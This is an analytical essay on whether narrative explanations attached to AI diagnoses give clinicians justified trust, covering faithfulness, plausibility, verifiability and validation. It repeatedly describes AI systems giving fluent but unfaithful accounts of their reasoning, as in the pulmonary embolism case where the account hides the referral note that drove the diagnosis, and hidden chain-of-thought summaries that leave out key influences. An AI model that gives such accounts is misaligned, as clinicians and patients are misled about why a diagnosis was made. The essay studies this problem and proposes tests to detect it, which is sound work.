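# Whether narrative explanations of AI diagnoses give clinicians good reason to trust them

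## What a narrative explanation is and what justified trust requires

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give clinicians information or advice while they care for a particular patient. Simple ones warn of a drug interaction or remind a doctor that a blood test is due. Diagnostic ones take in symptoms, test results, scans or the text of the medical record and propose one or more diagnoses, and the clinician must judge which are right. Early systems used rules that medical experts helped write. Most current ones use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of past cases. Nobody can read the resulting settings as a list of reasons.

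Partly for that reason, developers now often attach a narrative explanation to the diagnosis, which is a written account, in ordinary clinical language, of how findings led to it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes a description, which restates how much each input counted, from a narrative, which connects the inputs to the decision in a story of causes and effects. A narrative helps if it leads clinicians to accept more of the correct diagnoses and reject more of the wrong ones. If it raises acceptance of both equally, it makes the system more persuasive without helping clinicians tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

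Suppose a patient comes to hospital with a referral note, and an AI system reads the record and diagnoses pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Its explanation cites a fast pulse and a recent flight. Both are in the record, and doctors do associate both with clots. But the referral note also contains "?PE", medical shorthand for "could this be a pulmonary embolism?", and the note produced the diagnosis. The system gives a different diagnosis when the note is deleted, but still diagnoses pulmonary embolism when the pulse and flight are deleted and the note is kept. The explanation does not mention the note. A clinician who reads it will suppose that the system based its diagnosis on the patient's signs, and will wrongly count that diagnosis as a second opinion supporting the referring doctor's suspicion.

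### Where the text comes from

Whether an account can leave out the "?PE" depends a good deal on how the system produces its text. The connection between text and computation is tightest in one of the oldest systems, MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise on the treatment of serious bacterial infections. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the conclusion. For example, if an organism is Gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) describes how the program explained itself. As it ran, it stored a "history tree" of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried, and whether the rule succeeded or why it failed. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY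 to see the rule it was applying, with the conditions already met listed separately from those still open. Typing HOW showed how the program had established an earlier finding. The developers wrote all the rules using about 60 building blocks, which had templates for turning them into English, so the sentence on the screen was a translation of the rule in use.

In one consultation, the user asked MYCIN how it had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*. The program listed three rules, which had brought the cumulative certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. It also listed the user's answer to question 9, which had already named *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. This answer, the counterpart of the "?PE" note, had brought the doctor's prior suspicion into the calculation. The explanation showed this because the program looked up the sources of the conclusion in its own record.

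MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the program's developers, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, and the group noticed that showing the rule in English would partly justify to a physician the question the program was asking. The chapter gives five reasons for wanting such explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It also mentions a later survey in which 200 physicians put high-quality explanation above every other requirement for a consultation system.

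MYCIN's explanations had a limit of another kind, which Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), found when he tried to teach medical students with them. One rule barred tetracycline for patients under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, and this reason was nowhere in the program. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule; it could not show why the rule was good medicine. Nor could it give a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, since it simply tried the relevant rules in the order in which people had entered them. (Physicians did not always do better. Clancey found that they very often could not say why the rules they themselves followed were correct.)

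A machine-learning model has no rules to print, so developers commonly add a post-hoc explanation, one that a program produces after the prediction. Many start from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. In symbols,

f(x) = E[f(X)] + Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x),

where f(x) is the prediction for this patient, E[f(X)] the average prediction, and each Φ the contribution of one of the d inputs. If the average risk is 10 per cent and this patient's is 34, SHAP might assign 12 points to the pulse, 9 to age and 3 to oxygen level. A language model then turns the figures into prose.

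In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a table of a predictive model's inputs with their SHAP values, the predicted class, and whether the prediction was accurate. They asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made the prediction. The story was to use only the largest SHAP values, run to at most eight sentences and end with a summary. They chose the length limit and the summary partly because they can make a narrative more persuasive. Over 90 per cent of the general audience they surveyed found the stories convincing, though the predictions concerned football matches, school results and loans rather than patients. The paper also defines a variant, "LLMstories", in which the language model receives the inputs and the prediction but no SHAP values, so it has no information about how the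 predictive model reached its answer. Given the record of the patient in the invented case and the words "pulmonary embolism", it would very likely write about the pulse and the flight, as any medical student would.

A language model given SHAP values in its prompt may write a narrative that follows them closely. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system of this type, reports that its narratives covered 0.942 of the total SHAP weight on average over 30 runs, and that they scored 0.793 on a measure of sense-making, compared with 0.270 for the bare SHAP values. But coverage only measures how much of the SHAP weight the narrative includes. The language model can also add background assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values, as *How good is my story?* (2024) points out. SHAP values can also be a weak guide to the predictive model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect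 Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) works through a hypothetical doctor's intuitive reading of SHAP values and finds that it depends on assumptions that may fail in complex models. A narrative built on that reading depends on the same assumptions, and it hides the numbers that might have led a clinician to question them.

Another design connects the text generator to the diagnostic model. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* as an alternative to saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. In their view, a saliency map shows how much a region mattered but not why. Their text generator receives the classifier's internal representation of the X-ray, its predictions for ten conditions, and the name of the condition to explain. During training, errors in the text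 also change the classifier, with the aim that its representations carry the right reasoning. Kayser and colleagues call such models self-explaining.

The generator was trained on 38,003 explanatory sentences from radiologists' reports, which the researchers found using phrases such as "compatible with". It therefore learned what a radiologist would write about an image with a given diagnosis. Nothing in that training rewards it for reporting which features the classifier used. If the classifier had relied on an irrelevant mark on the film, the generator would have few examples of sentences reporting such a thing, especially since the researchers filtered out explanations based on patient history or technical details of the scan. They scored explanations only where the diagnosis was right, and a clinician rated the best system's sentences at 2.90 out of 5, against 3.20 for the radiologists'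 own. Those ratings measure only the medical quality of the explanations. *WeNLEX* (2026), a later paper on the same task, still describes this dataset as the only known collection of written explanations for chest X-ray classification.

Large language models can also give the diagnosis and the account in a single text. Such a model writes a word or part of a word at a time, computing each piece from the patient record and its own words so far. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that the model writes before or along with its answer. Steps written before the diagnosis are part of the input from which the model computes it, so they can influence it, unlike reasons written afterwards or any other post-hoc explanation. But the model can also compute "pulmonary embolism" directly from "?PE" in the record, with the sentences about pulse and flight contributing little or nothing. Experiments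 are needed to establish how often this happens.

Some commercial systems hide the chain of thought and show the user a model-written summary, which adds a second point where information can be lost. The hidden text might discuss the referral note at length while the summary omits it as a minor detail, and a clinician who sees only the summary would not know. A process record, by contrast, is a log that software keeps of the documents a system retrieved, the tools it called and the tests it requested. MYCIN's history tree was an early and unusually complete example.

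### Correct, convincing and faithful

Someone who calls an explanation good may mean that it is correct, plausible or faithful. Explanation correctness is whether its medical statements are true of the patient, whatever caused the model's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of the other two: plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For a diagnosis, faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reports what caused the answer. Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with good argument for the right answer, since a good argument exists independently of any model's decision process.

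The explanation in the pulmonary embolism case is correct and plausible but not faithful. Other combinations are possible. Suppose an X-ray classifier has learned to treat a metal marker in the corner of the film as a sign of pneumonia, because the hospital that used such markers had sicker patients. An explanation stating that the marker indicates pneumonia would be faithful, but it would be medically false and no radiologist would believe it. Suppose instead that an explanation cites crackles at the base of the left lung, when the patient's lungs are clear and the model's output depended on age. That explanation is neither correct nor faithful, but it is plausible to a clinician who has not yet listened to the patient's lungs. A list of forty accurate laboratory values that did not affect the output and have no bearing on the diagnosis is correct, but neither plausible nor faithful.

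These properties differ in who can check them. A clinician can check correctness against the chart or at the bedside. Plausibility needs no checking, since it is the impression the text makes. Even an expert reader cannot judge faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it believing that it shows the model's reasoning. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Their related paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020),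 treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in its own right.

An unfaithful explanation may still be useful to a clinician, as a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system reads text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have no connection with the computation, but users would still do better with them, because they would find the punctuation odd and reject the answer. The highlights help because their appearance varies with the correctness of the answer. Explanations may have this property whether or not they are faithful, but neither kind is guaranteed to have it.

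### Trust, reliance and justified trust

Reliance is acting on the AI's advice. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions. An experimenter can count these acceptances without asking anyone how they feel. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. One source is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Trust is an attitude, and it can exist without reliance, just as reliance can exist without trust. A tired doctor may follow advice that she distrusts, and a confident doctor may trust a system but never need it.

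*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives a careful account of what makes such trust appropriate. It defines trusting an AI model as believing that the model can keep to a "contract", meaning some specific behaviour the person expects of it, and accepting being vulnerable if it does not. Trust therefore requires risk. A clinician who is already sure of the diagnosis risks nothing when the model agrees, and a study that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not, on this view, measure trust.

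The contract that matters in diagnosis is correctness. Trust in a model's correctness, they argue, is fundamentally a matter of having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time is no better than a coin. If an explanation shows users that the model is right more often for some groups of patients than for others, they can now use it, even though its accuracy has not changed. Even when a model's average accuracy is high, a clinician needs more information to know which answers to reject.

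Trust is warranted, in their terms, when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would also change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since both cost money, but a developer could ruin the predictions without changing the interface, and a user who trusted the interface would not notice. Fluent clinical prose can also produce unwarranted trust, because a language model can write as smoothly about a wrong diagnosis as about a right one. An experiment can test for this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Even if the patient in the invented case does have a clot and the clinician was right to treat, the clinician's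 trust was unwarranted if it came from how well the account read.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of warranted trust, which they compare to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her claims or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. The first kind, intrinsic trust, requires that the user understands the model's true reasoning process and finds that it matches good reasoning. An unfaithful narrative cannot provide this, even if its medicine is sound, because the reader is approving reasoning that the model did not use. The second kind, extrinsic trust, depends on tests whose cases resemble the patients for whom the clinician will use the system, and it needs no explanation. The highlights in the punctuation example would warrant extrinsic trust if they had proved reliable, as a warning light does, but they would give no insight into the model's reasoning.

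Their terms differ slightly from this report's. They use "reliance" only for machines to which people attribute no intentions, and they note that sociologists call trust justified when the trusted party did not in fact let the other down. In this report, justified trust is close to what they call warranted trust. It rests on good evidence that the system is right, and it falls when that evidence is missing.

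By that standard, the account in the pulmonary embolism case fails because it omits the influence of the referral note. The system follows the note, so it will be right about pulmonary embolism only when the referring doctor's suspicion is right, and the clinician can't tell from the account whether this is such a case. The account would cite the pulse and the flight in much the same way for a patient with a clot and for a patient with pneumonia who had also flown. A clinician who knew about the note's influence would treat the output as a repetition of the referral rather than a second opinion, and would look for independent evidence, such as a scan of the lung arteries.

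## Arguments for and against trusting a diagnosis because of its explanation

A doctor who gets only a diagnosis from an AI system can accept it or work through the case herself. If the system also explains the diagnosis, she can check the explanation. The argument from checking has three premises: the explanation makes claims about the patient, the doctor can verify those claims, and the claims, once verified, support the diagnosis. If all three are true, she has good reason to accept the diagnosis.

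In a hypothetical case, an AI system reads the record of a man who has been tired and losing weight for months. It diagnoses Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. Its explanation cites low sodium, high potassium, darkened skin in the creases of his palms, very low morning cortisol and high ACTH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the adrenals. His doctor finds the four blood results in his chart and checks his palms. She knows that very low cortisol with high ACTH points to failing adrenals, so she is right to be convinced even if she knows nothing about the AI system.

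Few accounts are as easy to check as this one, and any of the premises can fail.

### Does the account make claims that could be false?

Some explanations are so vague that they are hard to check. "The overall clinical picture suggests adrenal disease" sounds like an explanation, but a doctor could read the whole chart without finding anything that contradicts it. Heat maps have a related defect, which Holm (2023) discusses as the interpretability gap in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. The colours show which area of a lung image influenced the model's diagnosis, but not which feature in that area mattered. The clinician has to guess the feature, and she will probably choose the one she considers important herself.

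Holm suggests that adding written text would narrow the gap. A phrase such as "hazy opacity at the left base" is at least a claim about the image that a radiologist can dispute. But the text closes the gap only if it names the feature the model used. A text generator trained on radiologists' reports may name the feature a radiologist would have assumed, whether or not the model used it.

The problem is smaller when the model's input is a medical record. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a glucose level has a meaning of its own, whereas a single pixel does not. If an explanation singles out glucose and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether a prediction based on them is sensible.

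### Can the clinician verify them?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation of AI advice improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps her verify the recommendation. In their main example, a person must decide whether to believe an AI's answer that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Given only the answer, she can trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but probably very slow to find.

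Even in the maze, checking a drawn path can show that a solution exists but not that none exists. If the path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another one that works. Similarly, a patient may have Addison's disease even if the argument for it is bad.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments. For each, they ask whether people given AI advice with an explanation did better than both people alone and the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. They count five clear successes, and they judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's advice in those five and in none of the others. In three other comparisons, people given advice with an explanation also beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its level of confidence.

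The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when they already had the results. It also gives little direct reason to expect similar success in medicine, since the five successes came from solving mazes and answering questions, and the only medical comparison, on treating sepsis, was among the failures. Written reasons accompanied the advice in four of the successes but also in two of the failures, so putting an explanation into prose does not by itself make it checkable.

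How much a clinician can verify depends on the kind of claim. She can look up a potassium level in seconds, but she has to judge by eye whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a real opacity, using the same skill that the AI's advice was meant to supplement. Fok and Weld draw on research into human groups, which found that a member with the right answer can win over the rest only if the group has a shared language and enough information to settle the question. The others must also know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Two doctors discussing a case share a language, but they often lack the information because nobody has yet done the test that would settle the matter.

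### Do the verified claims support the diagnosis?

An explanation can be true in every detail and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI system classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words do appear in the review, so a reader who looks only at them will wrongly agree with the classification.

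Suppose the explanation for the Addison's disease diagnosis had cited only the tiredness, the low sodium and the high potassium. The doctor could have confirmed all three, but kidney disease or certain blood-pressure drugs can also cause them. A finding supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it is more likely with that diagnosis than with the alternatives. If the explanation doesn't mention the alternatives, the reader has to make that comparison.

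Fok and Weld describe a variant of the maze with three exits, in which the AI picks one as the nearest and draws the shortest path to it. They conjecture that this drawing would not help, because it gives the person no information about the other exits, but that drawing the shortest path to all three would. Nobody had tested this when they wrote. If they are right, a doctor choosing among several possible diagnoses needs the case for each of them, and a narrative written to justify one diagnosis gives her the case for only that one.

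### When the model did not use the argument

Suppose the system diagnosed Addison's disease because the referral came from a hormone clinic, where the disease is far more common than elsewhere, but its explanation does not mention the clinic. The doctor's argument still holds, because the cortisol and ACTH results support the diagnosis as well as they did before, and whether an argument is sound does not depend on who produced it or why.

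Fok and Weld defend this view by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but it is good enough for the decision at hand if others can check it. A faithful explanation, however, may be useless for checking. The complete list of weights in a large linear model shows exactly how the model computed its output, but no doctor could use the list to verify a diagnosis. They conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision.

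They are right when the evidence settles the question, but in that case the doctor is hardly trusting the system. It gave her a hypothesis and a list of places to look, and she would have reached the same conclusion if a medical student had given her the same list.

Most cases are less clear. Suppose the cortisol is borderline and the ACTH result has not come back. The remaining findings make Addison's disease only a serious possibility. The doctor becomes more confident than that because a system with a good record has reached this diagnosis, apparently by weighing these findings together with others. Whether her extra confidence is justified depends on what the system actually did. If it responded to the name of the clinic, its diagnosis repeats what the referral had already told her, as happened with the "?PE" in the referral note for the patient with the suspected lung clot, and she has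 counted the same evidence twice.

An unfaithful account can also be selective. The record of a long hospital stay contains hundreds of results, so a language model that has to justify a diagnosis of Addison's disease can cite a man's tiredness and low sodium but leave out a blood pressure that is higher than expected for the disease. If asked to justify an underactive thyroid in the same man, it could cite the same two findings and add a slow pulse. Lawyers' briefs are selective in the same way, and judges can cope with them partly because the other side also files one.

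A faithful explanation would include the findings that counted against the diagnosis and show how little weight the model gave them. Cinà and colleagues describe how a clinician could use this. If the explanation indicates that the model treated certain laboratory results as harmless, but she finds them worrying, she can distrust the prediction for this patient. She has good reason to do so only if the model really did treat them as harmless. If the explanation is wrong about that, she may reject a correct diagnosis.

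The faithfulness of an explanation matters most when the doctor uses the system on later patients. A doctor who knows that the system responds to the clinic's name will discount its diagnosis of Addison's disease in patients from that clinic, and will watch for missed cases among those who come through the emergency department. A doctor who has read only about sodium and potassium will expect the system to do well wherever the blood results are clear. Fok and Weld accept this, saying that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do and predict whether its reasoning will hold in new cases. Their claim about verifiability applies only to individual decisions.

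Rich Caruana and colleagues found a case where knowing which factors affected a prediction could save lives. Models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care protected them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go home would have taken away that protection. Someone who sees that asthma lowered the predicted risk can notice this danger, but a narrative generator would hide it by leaving asthma out because a lung disease seems unlikely to lower risk.

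Even a faithful explanation will not expose most errors. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. They think such obvious failures are rare, because an AI's reason for a bad decision often looks plausible. Even when the reason is plainly bad, the diagnosis may still be correct, so the doctor has to work through the case from the beginning and the explanation saves her no time.

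### How far a convincing account should move a doctor

In practice doctors rarely check everything. They read the account, check a little and end up more or less convinced. How much that impression is worth depends on how often accounts of right and wrong diagnoses produce it:

posterior odds that the AI is right = prior odds × P(account convinces | AI right) / P(account convinces | AI wrong)

The prior odds are the odds of a correct diagnosis before the doctor reads the account. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. P(account convinces | AI right) is the share of correct diagnoses whose accounts convince her, and the term below it is the share of wrong diagnoses whose accounts do. If an account doesn't convince her, the formula instead uses the shares of correct and wrong diagnoses whose accounts don't convince her.

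Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is right 80 per cent of the time, and that its accounts convince the doctor in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a convincing account raises the odds from 4 to 6, a probability of about 86 per cent. For an unconvincing account the ratio is 0.1/0.4, which lowers the odds to 1, or 50 per cent. Over 1,000 patients the figures look like this:

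| | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account convinces | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Account does not convince | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Most of the benefit comes from the 160 diagnoses with unconvincing accounts. If the doctor accepts the other 840 diagnoses and works through these 160 cases herself, getting 65 per cent of them right, the total is 824 correct diagnoses instead of 800. If she gets only half of them right, the 160 work-ups don't raise the total. In both cases she accepts 120 wrong diagnoses, and she is more confident in each of them than she was before she read the account.

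If an AI's diagnosis has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and its explanations convince a doctor 90 per cent of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability that the diagnosis is right therefore stays at 80 per cent whether or not the explanation convinces her. She would do equally well without reading it, though she might not feel that way.

Better writing can make an account a worse guide to whether a diagnosis is right. If the developer of the first system improved its prose until the accounts convinced the clinician for 98 per cent of right diagnoses and 95 per cent of wrong ones, she would find nearly every account convincing and would probably rate the new version higher in a survey. But a convincing account would raise the probability that a diagnosis is right only from 80 to 80.5 per cent, and the number of wrong diagnoses that convince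 her would rise from 120 to 190.

The formula has no term for faithfulness. An unfaithful account can still help, as the punctuation highlights did in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. It can help, for instance, if the text generator has to invent evidence for wrong diagnoses and the doctor can see that the evidence is missing from the chart. A faithful account is useless if the model's bad reasons look as good as its good ones. The doctor needs to know how much more often accounts of right diagnoses convince clinicians than accounts of wrong ones do, and she can't learn this from the accounts themselves. Someone has to show clinicians both kinds and count how often each convinces them, as several experimenters have done.

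### Why a coherent story convinces

Well before language models existed, psychologists had reasons to expect that explanations of wrong diagnoses would often convince people. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) had people listen to evidence from a murder trial and give a verdict. Everyone heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in witness order, scattered among the people who testified to it. When the prosecution's evidence came in story order and the defence's in witness order, 78 per cent chose a guilty verdict. When the orders were swapped, 31 per cent did.

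According to Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors build a story of what happened, rather than adding up the evidence item by item, and choose the verdict that fits it best. They are more confident when the story covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good competitor. A narrative explanation gives the clinician a finished story for one diagnosis, without a competing one. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits illustrates why this is a weakness, but the lack of a competitor is likely to make the clinician more confident in the diagnosis.

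A second line of research concerns how well people judge their own understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students gave lower ratings after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of procedures or film plots, so it was more than general overconfidence. People seem especially poor at noticing gaps in their understanding of how things work.

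The students discovered their ignorance by having to write an explanation, but a doctor who only reads one doesn't have her understanding tested in this way. She may mistake following each sentence for understanding how the system reached its diagnosis. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression a post-hoc rationale gives people that they understand the model better.

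Neither experiment involved doctors or AI, and doctors have training that jurors lack. A doctor who has seen twenty cases of Addison's disease has competing stories of her own. The studies that Fok and Weld review give some reason to think the effects carry over to AI advice, though not necessarily to medicine. In several of them, adding an explanation increased people's trust in a recommendation, in one study regardless of the explanation's quality. People who saw the explanation before forming their own view also tended to anchor on it.

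### Trusting tested performance instead

If a good explanation is such uncertain evidence, a doctor might do better to ignore it and ask how often the system has been right. Holm calls this the Validation View, on which clinicians may use a system's output without an explanation once the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. He contrasts it with the Explanation View, on which a clinician must have an explanation of why the system produced that particular output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) favor validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They reject current explanation methods as a way to justify decisions about individual patients, and ask instead for rigorous testing across many populations.

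Much of the support for this view comes from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still are not certain why lithium steadies mood, but they had evidence that both drugs helped. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The reasoning was easy to follow and sounded right, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that it was false.

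Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a clinician is justified in believing a system's result if it came from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, staff using a system that calculates chemotherapy doses are justified in believing that a given dose is right because the system is reliable, even though they cannot follow its calculation. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

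They also argue that explaining an opaque system only moves the problem, because the program that produces the explanation is usually opaque too. This argument applies fully to narratives, since the language models that write them are among the least transparent programs in use. But it applies only to claims in the narrative about the diagnostic model. A doctor can check a claim about the patient's sodium against the chart, regardless of what wrote it.

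Holm replies instead that a simplified account of an AI model might explain its behaviour, just as the ideal gas law helps physicists explain the behaviour of real gases despite leaving out a good deal about them. He adds that explanation methods would first have to meet the standard of idealised models that scientists have validated. Physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, but a doctor reading a narrative has no comparable guide.

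A reliable system can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that grades the severity of cancers. A toxic factory has raised the risk of serious cancer in one postal district, and the system has learned to grade doubtful scans from that district as severe. This is right at first, but the system may keep doing it after the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears. Some people then have operations they do not need, and the mistake is hard to spot because a patient whose harmless tumour has been removed looks just like one whom surgery has saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials, and not the four sources of evidence, would reveal the error. A faithful explanation that mentioned the postal district might have led clinicians to question the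 grades sooner, while a narrative about the tumour's size and shape would not have.

A more basic difficulty is that a test result is an average, which may not apply to the patient the doctor is treating. Suppose the system that is right 80 per cent of the time is right about 90 per cent of the 800 patients in every 1,000 who resemble the cases it learned from, but only 40 per cent of the other 200. If its accounts are convincing for 90 per cent of right diagnoses and 60 per cent of wrong ones, as before, a convincing account raises the probability that the diagnosis is right for one of those 200 from 40 to only 50 per cent, while a doctor who starts from the average will put it at 86 per cent.

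Defenders of testing can answer that this calls for more detailed testing rather than explanations. Fok and Weld compare the doctor to a photographer who knows that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow and overrides it there. The photographer knows when the camera fails but has no explanation of any single exposure. Hospitals could likewise publish a system's accuracy by patients' age, ward and other diseases. This works for exceptions that somebody has thought to look for. But patients differ in too many ways for anyone to test every combination, and a doctor who sees that the model has ignored a worrying result may find an exception that the published figures don't cover.

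Shared decisions between doctor and patient raise a separate objection. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman have a double mastectomy. Telling her that the system is very accurate does not give her what she needs to choose. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a similar case in which a patient asks why the computer thinks his lung nodule is cancer, and the radiologist has only a probability of 87 per cent and a heat map.

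Such patients first need a medical reason, which a doctor may be able to give without knowing how the model works. But Véliz and colleagues point out that a treatment recommendation may contain hidden judgments about how to weigh pain against extra years of life. Nobody could find those judgments in a medical textbook. The patient can object to them only if somebody can find out how the system actually produced its ranking.

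Durán and Jongsma do not want doctors to follow even a reliable system blindly. They give the example of a system that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and the prediction does not settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma also write at one point that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability does not require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that their commentators' most prominent worry concerns the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

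Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between validation and explanation, because developers should test every system thoroughly whether or not it provides explanations. They also question the comparison with drugs, since a diagnostic system may be more like an X-ray machine than like aspirin. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. Trials also often enrol unrepresentative patients, and they go out of date. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote offers a useful way to judge particular cases. He argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens a system's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with it. By that measure, a well-tested program that sharpens scans may need no explanation, while one that diagnoses from a whole medical record gives more cause for concern.

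### Letting the doctor ask questions

Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, propose that AI explanations should follow the steps radiologists use with colleagues, so that a radiologist can question the system at each step instead of only reading its account. They watched seven radiologists and six trainees explain 12 chest X-rays to colleagues. The speakers tended to point to a region of the image, name what was there in radiological terms, infer a likely condition, and then suggest a next step such as a CT scan. Along the way, they said how sure they were and mentioned alternatives.

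The research covered how people explain X-rays to each other and did not test AI explanations modelled on theirs. Explanations that resemble a colleague's could also mislead doctors. If an explanation follows the steps of a good radiologist, it will probably convince doctors more often, including when the diagnosis is wrong, unless their questioning exposes the error.

Fok and Weld discuss a related design in which the system recommends nothing. It presents the evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the choice to the person. A doctor using it could compare the possible diagnoses, but this would take more of her time. Fok and Weld also cite work in which interactive explanations reinforced people's biases.

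Cross-examination works in court partly because a lawyer can confront a witness with documents and other witnesses. Suppose the doctor asks the system whether it would still have diagnosed Addison's disease if the patient had come from another clinic. MYCIN could have answered from its record of the rules it had applied. A language model will produce a fluent reply, but that reply is more text of the same kind as its original account and may be no more accurate about the clinic's influence. It would be better to delete the clinic's name from the record, run the system again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

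## Tests of whether medical explanations reflect how the model reached its answer

In most studies of faithfulness, researchers change one thing in the input, for example by deleting the clinic's name from the record, then run the model again and compare the results. They do not need to see inside the model, so they can test commercial systems whose makers keep the details secret.

### Removing a reason or planting a hint

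In a removal test, a researcher deletes a finding that the explanation cites and runs the model again. Suppose the model diagnoses Addison's disease and its explanation cites the patient's low sodium. If the diagnosis changes when only the sodium result is deleted, that result probably mattered. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model did not need the result, and the explanation may have cited it only because it sounds right.

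In a hint test, the researcher runs a case and notes the model's answer, then runs it again with an added remark such as "I suspect an underactive thyroid". If the model switches to an underactive thyroid, the remark very probably caused the switch, and she can check whether the new explanation mentions the remark. The "?PE" in the referral note was in effect an accidental hint of this kind. Hint tests can expose real causes that an explanation leaves out, so they complement removal tests, which can expose stated reasons that had no effect.

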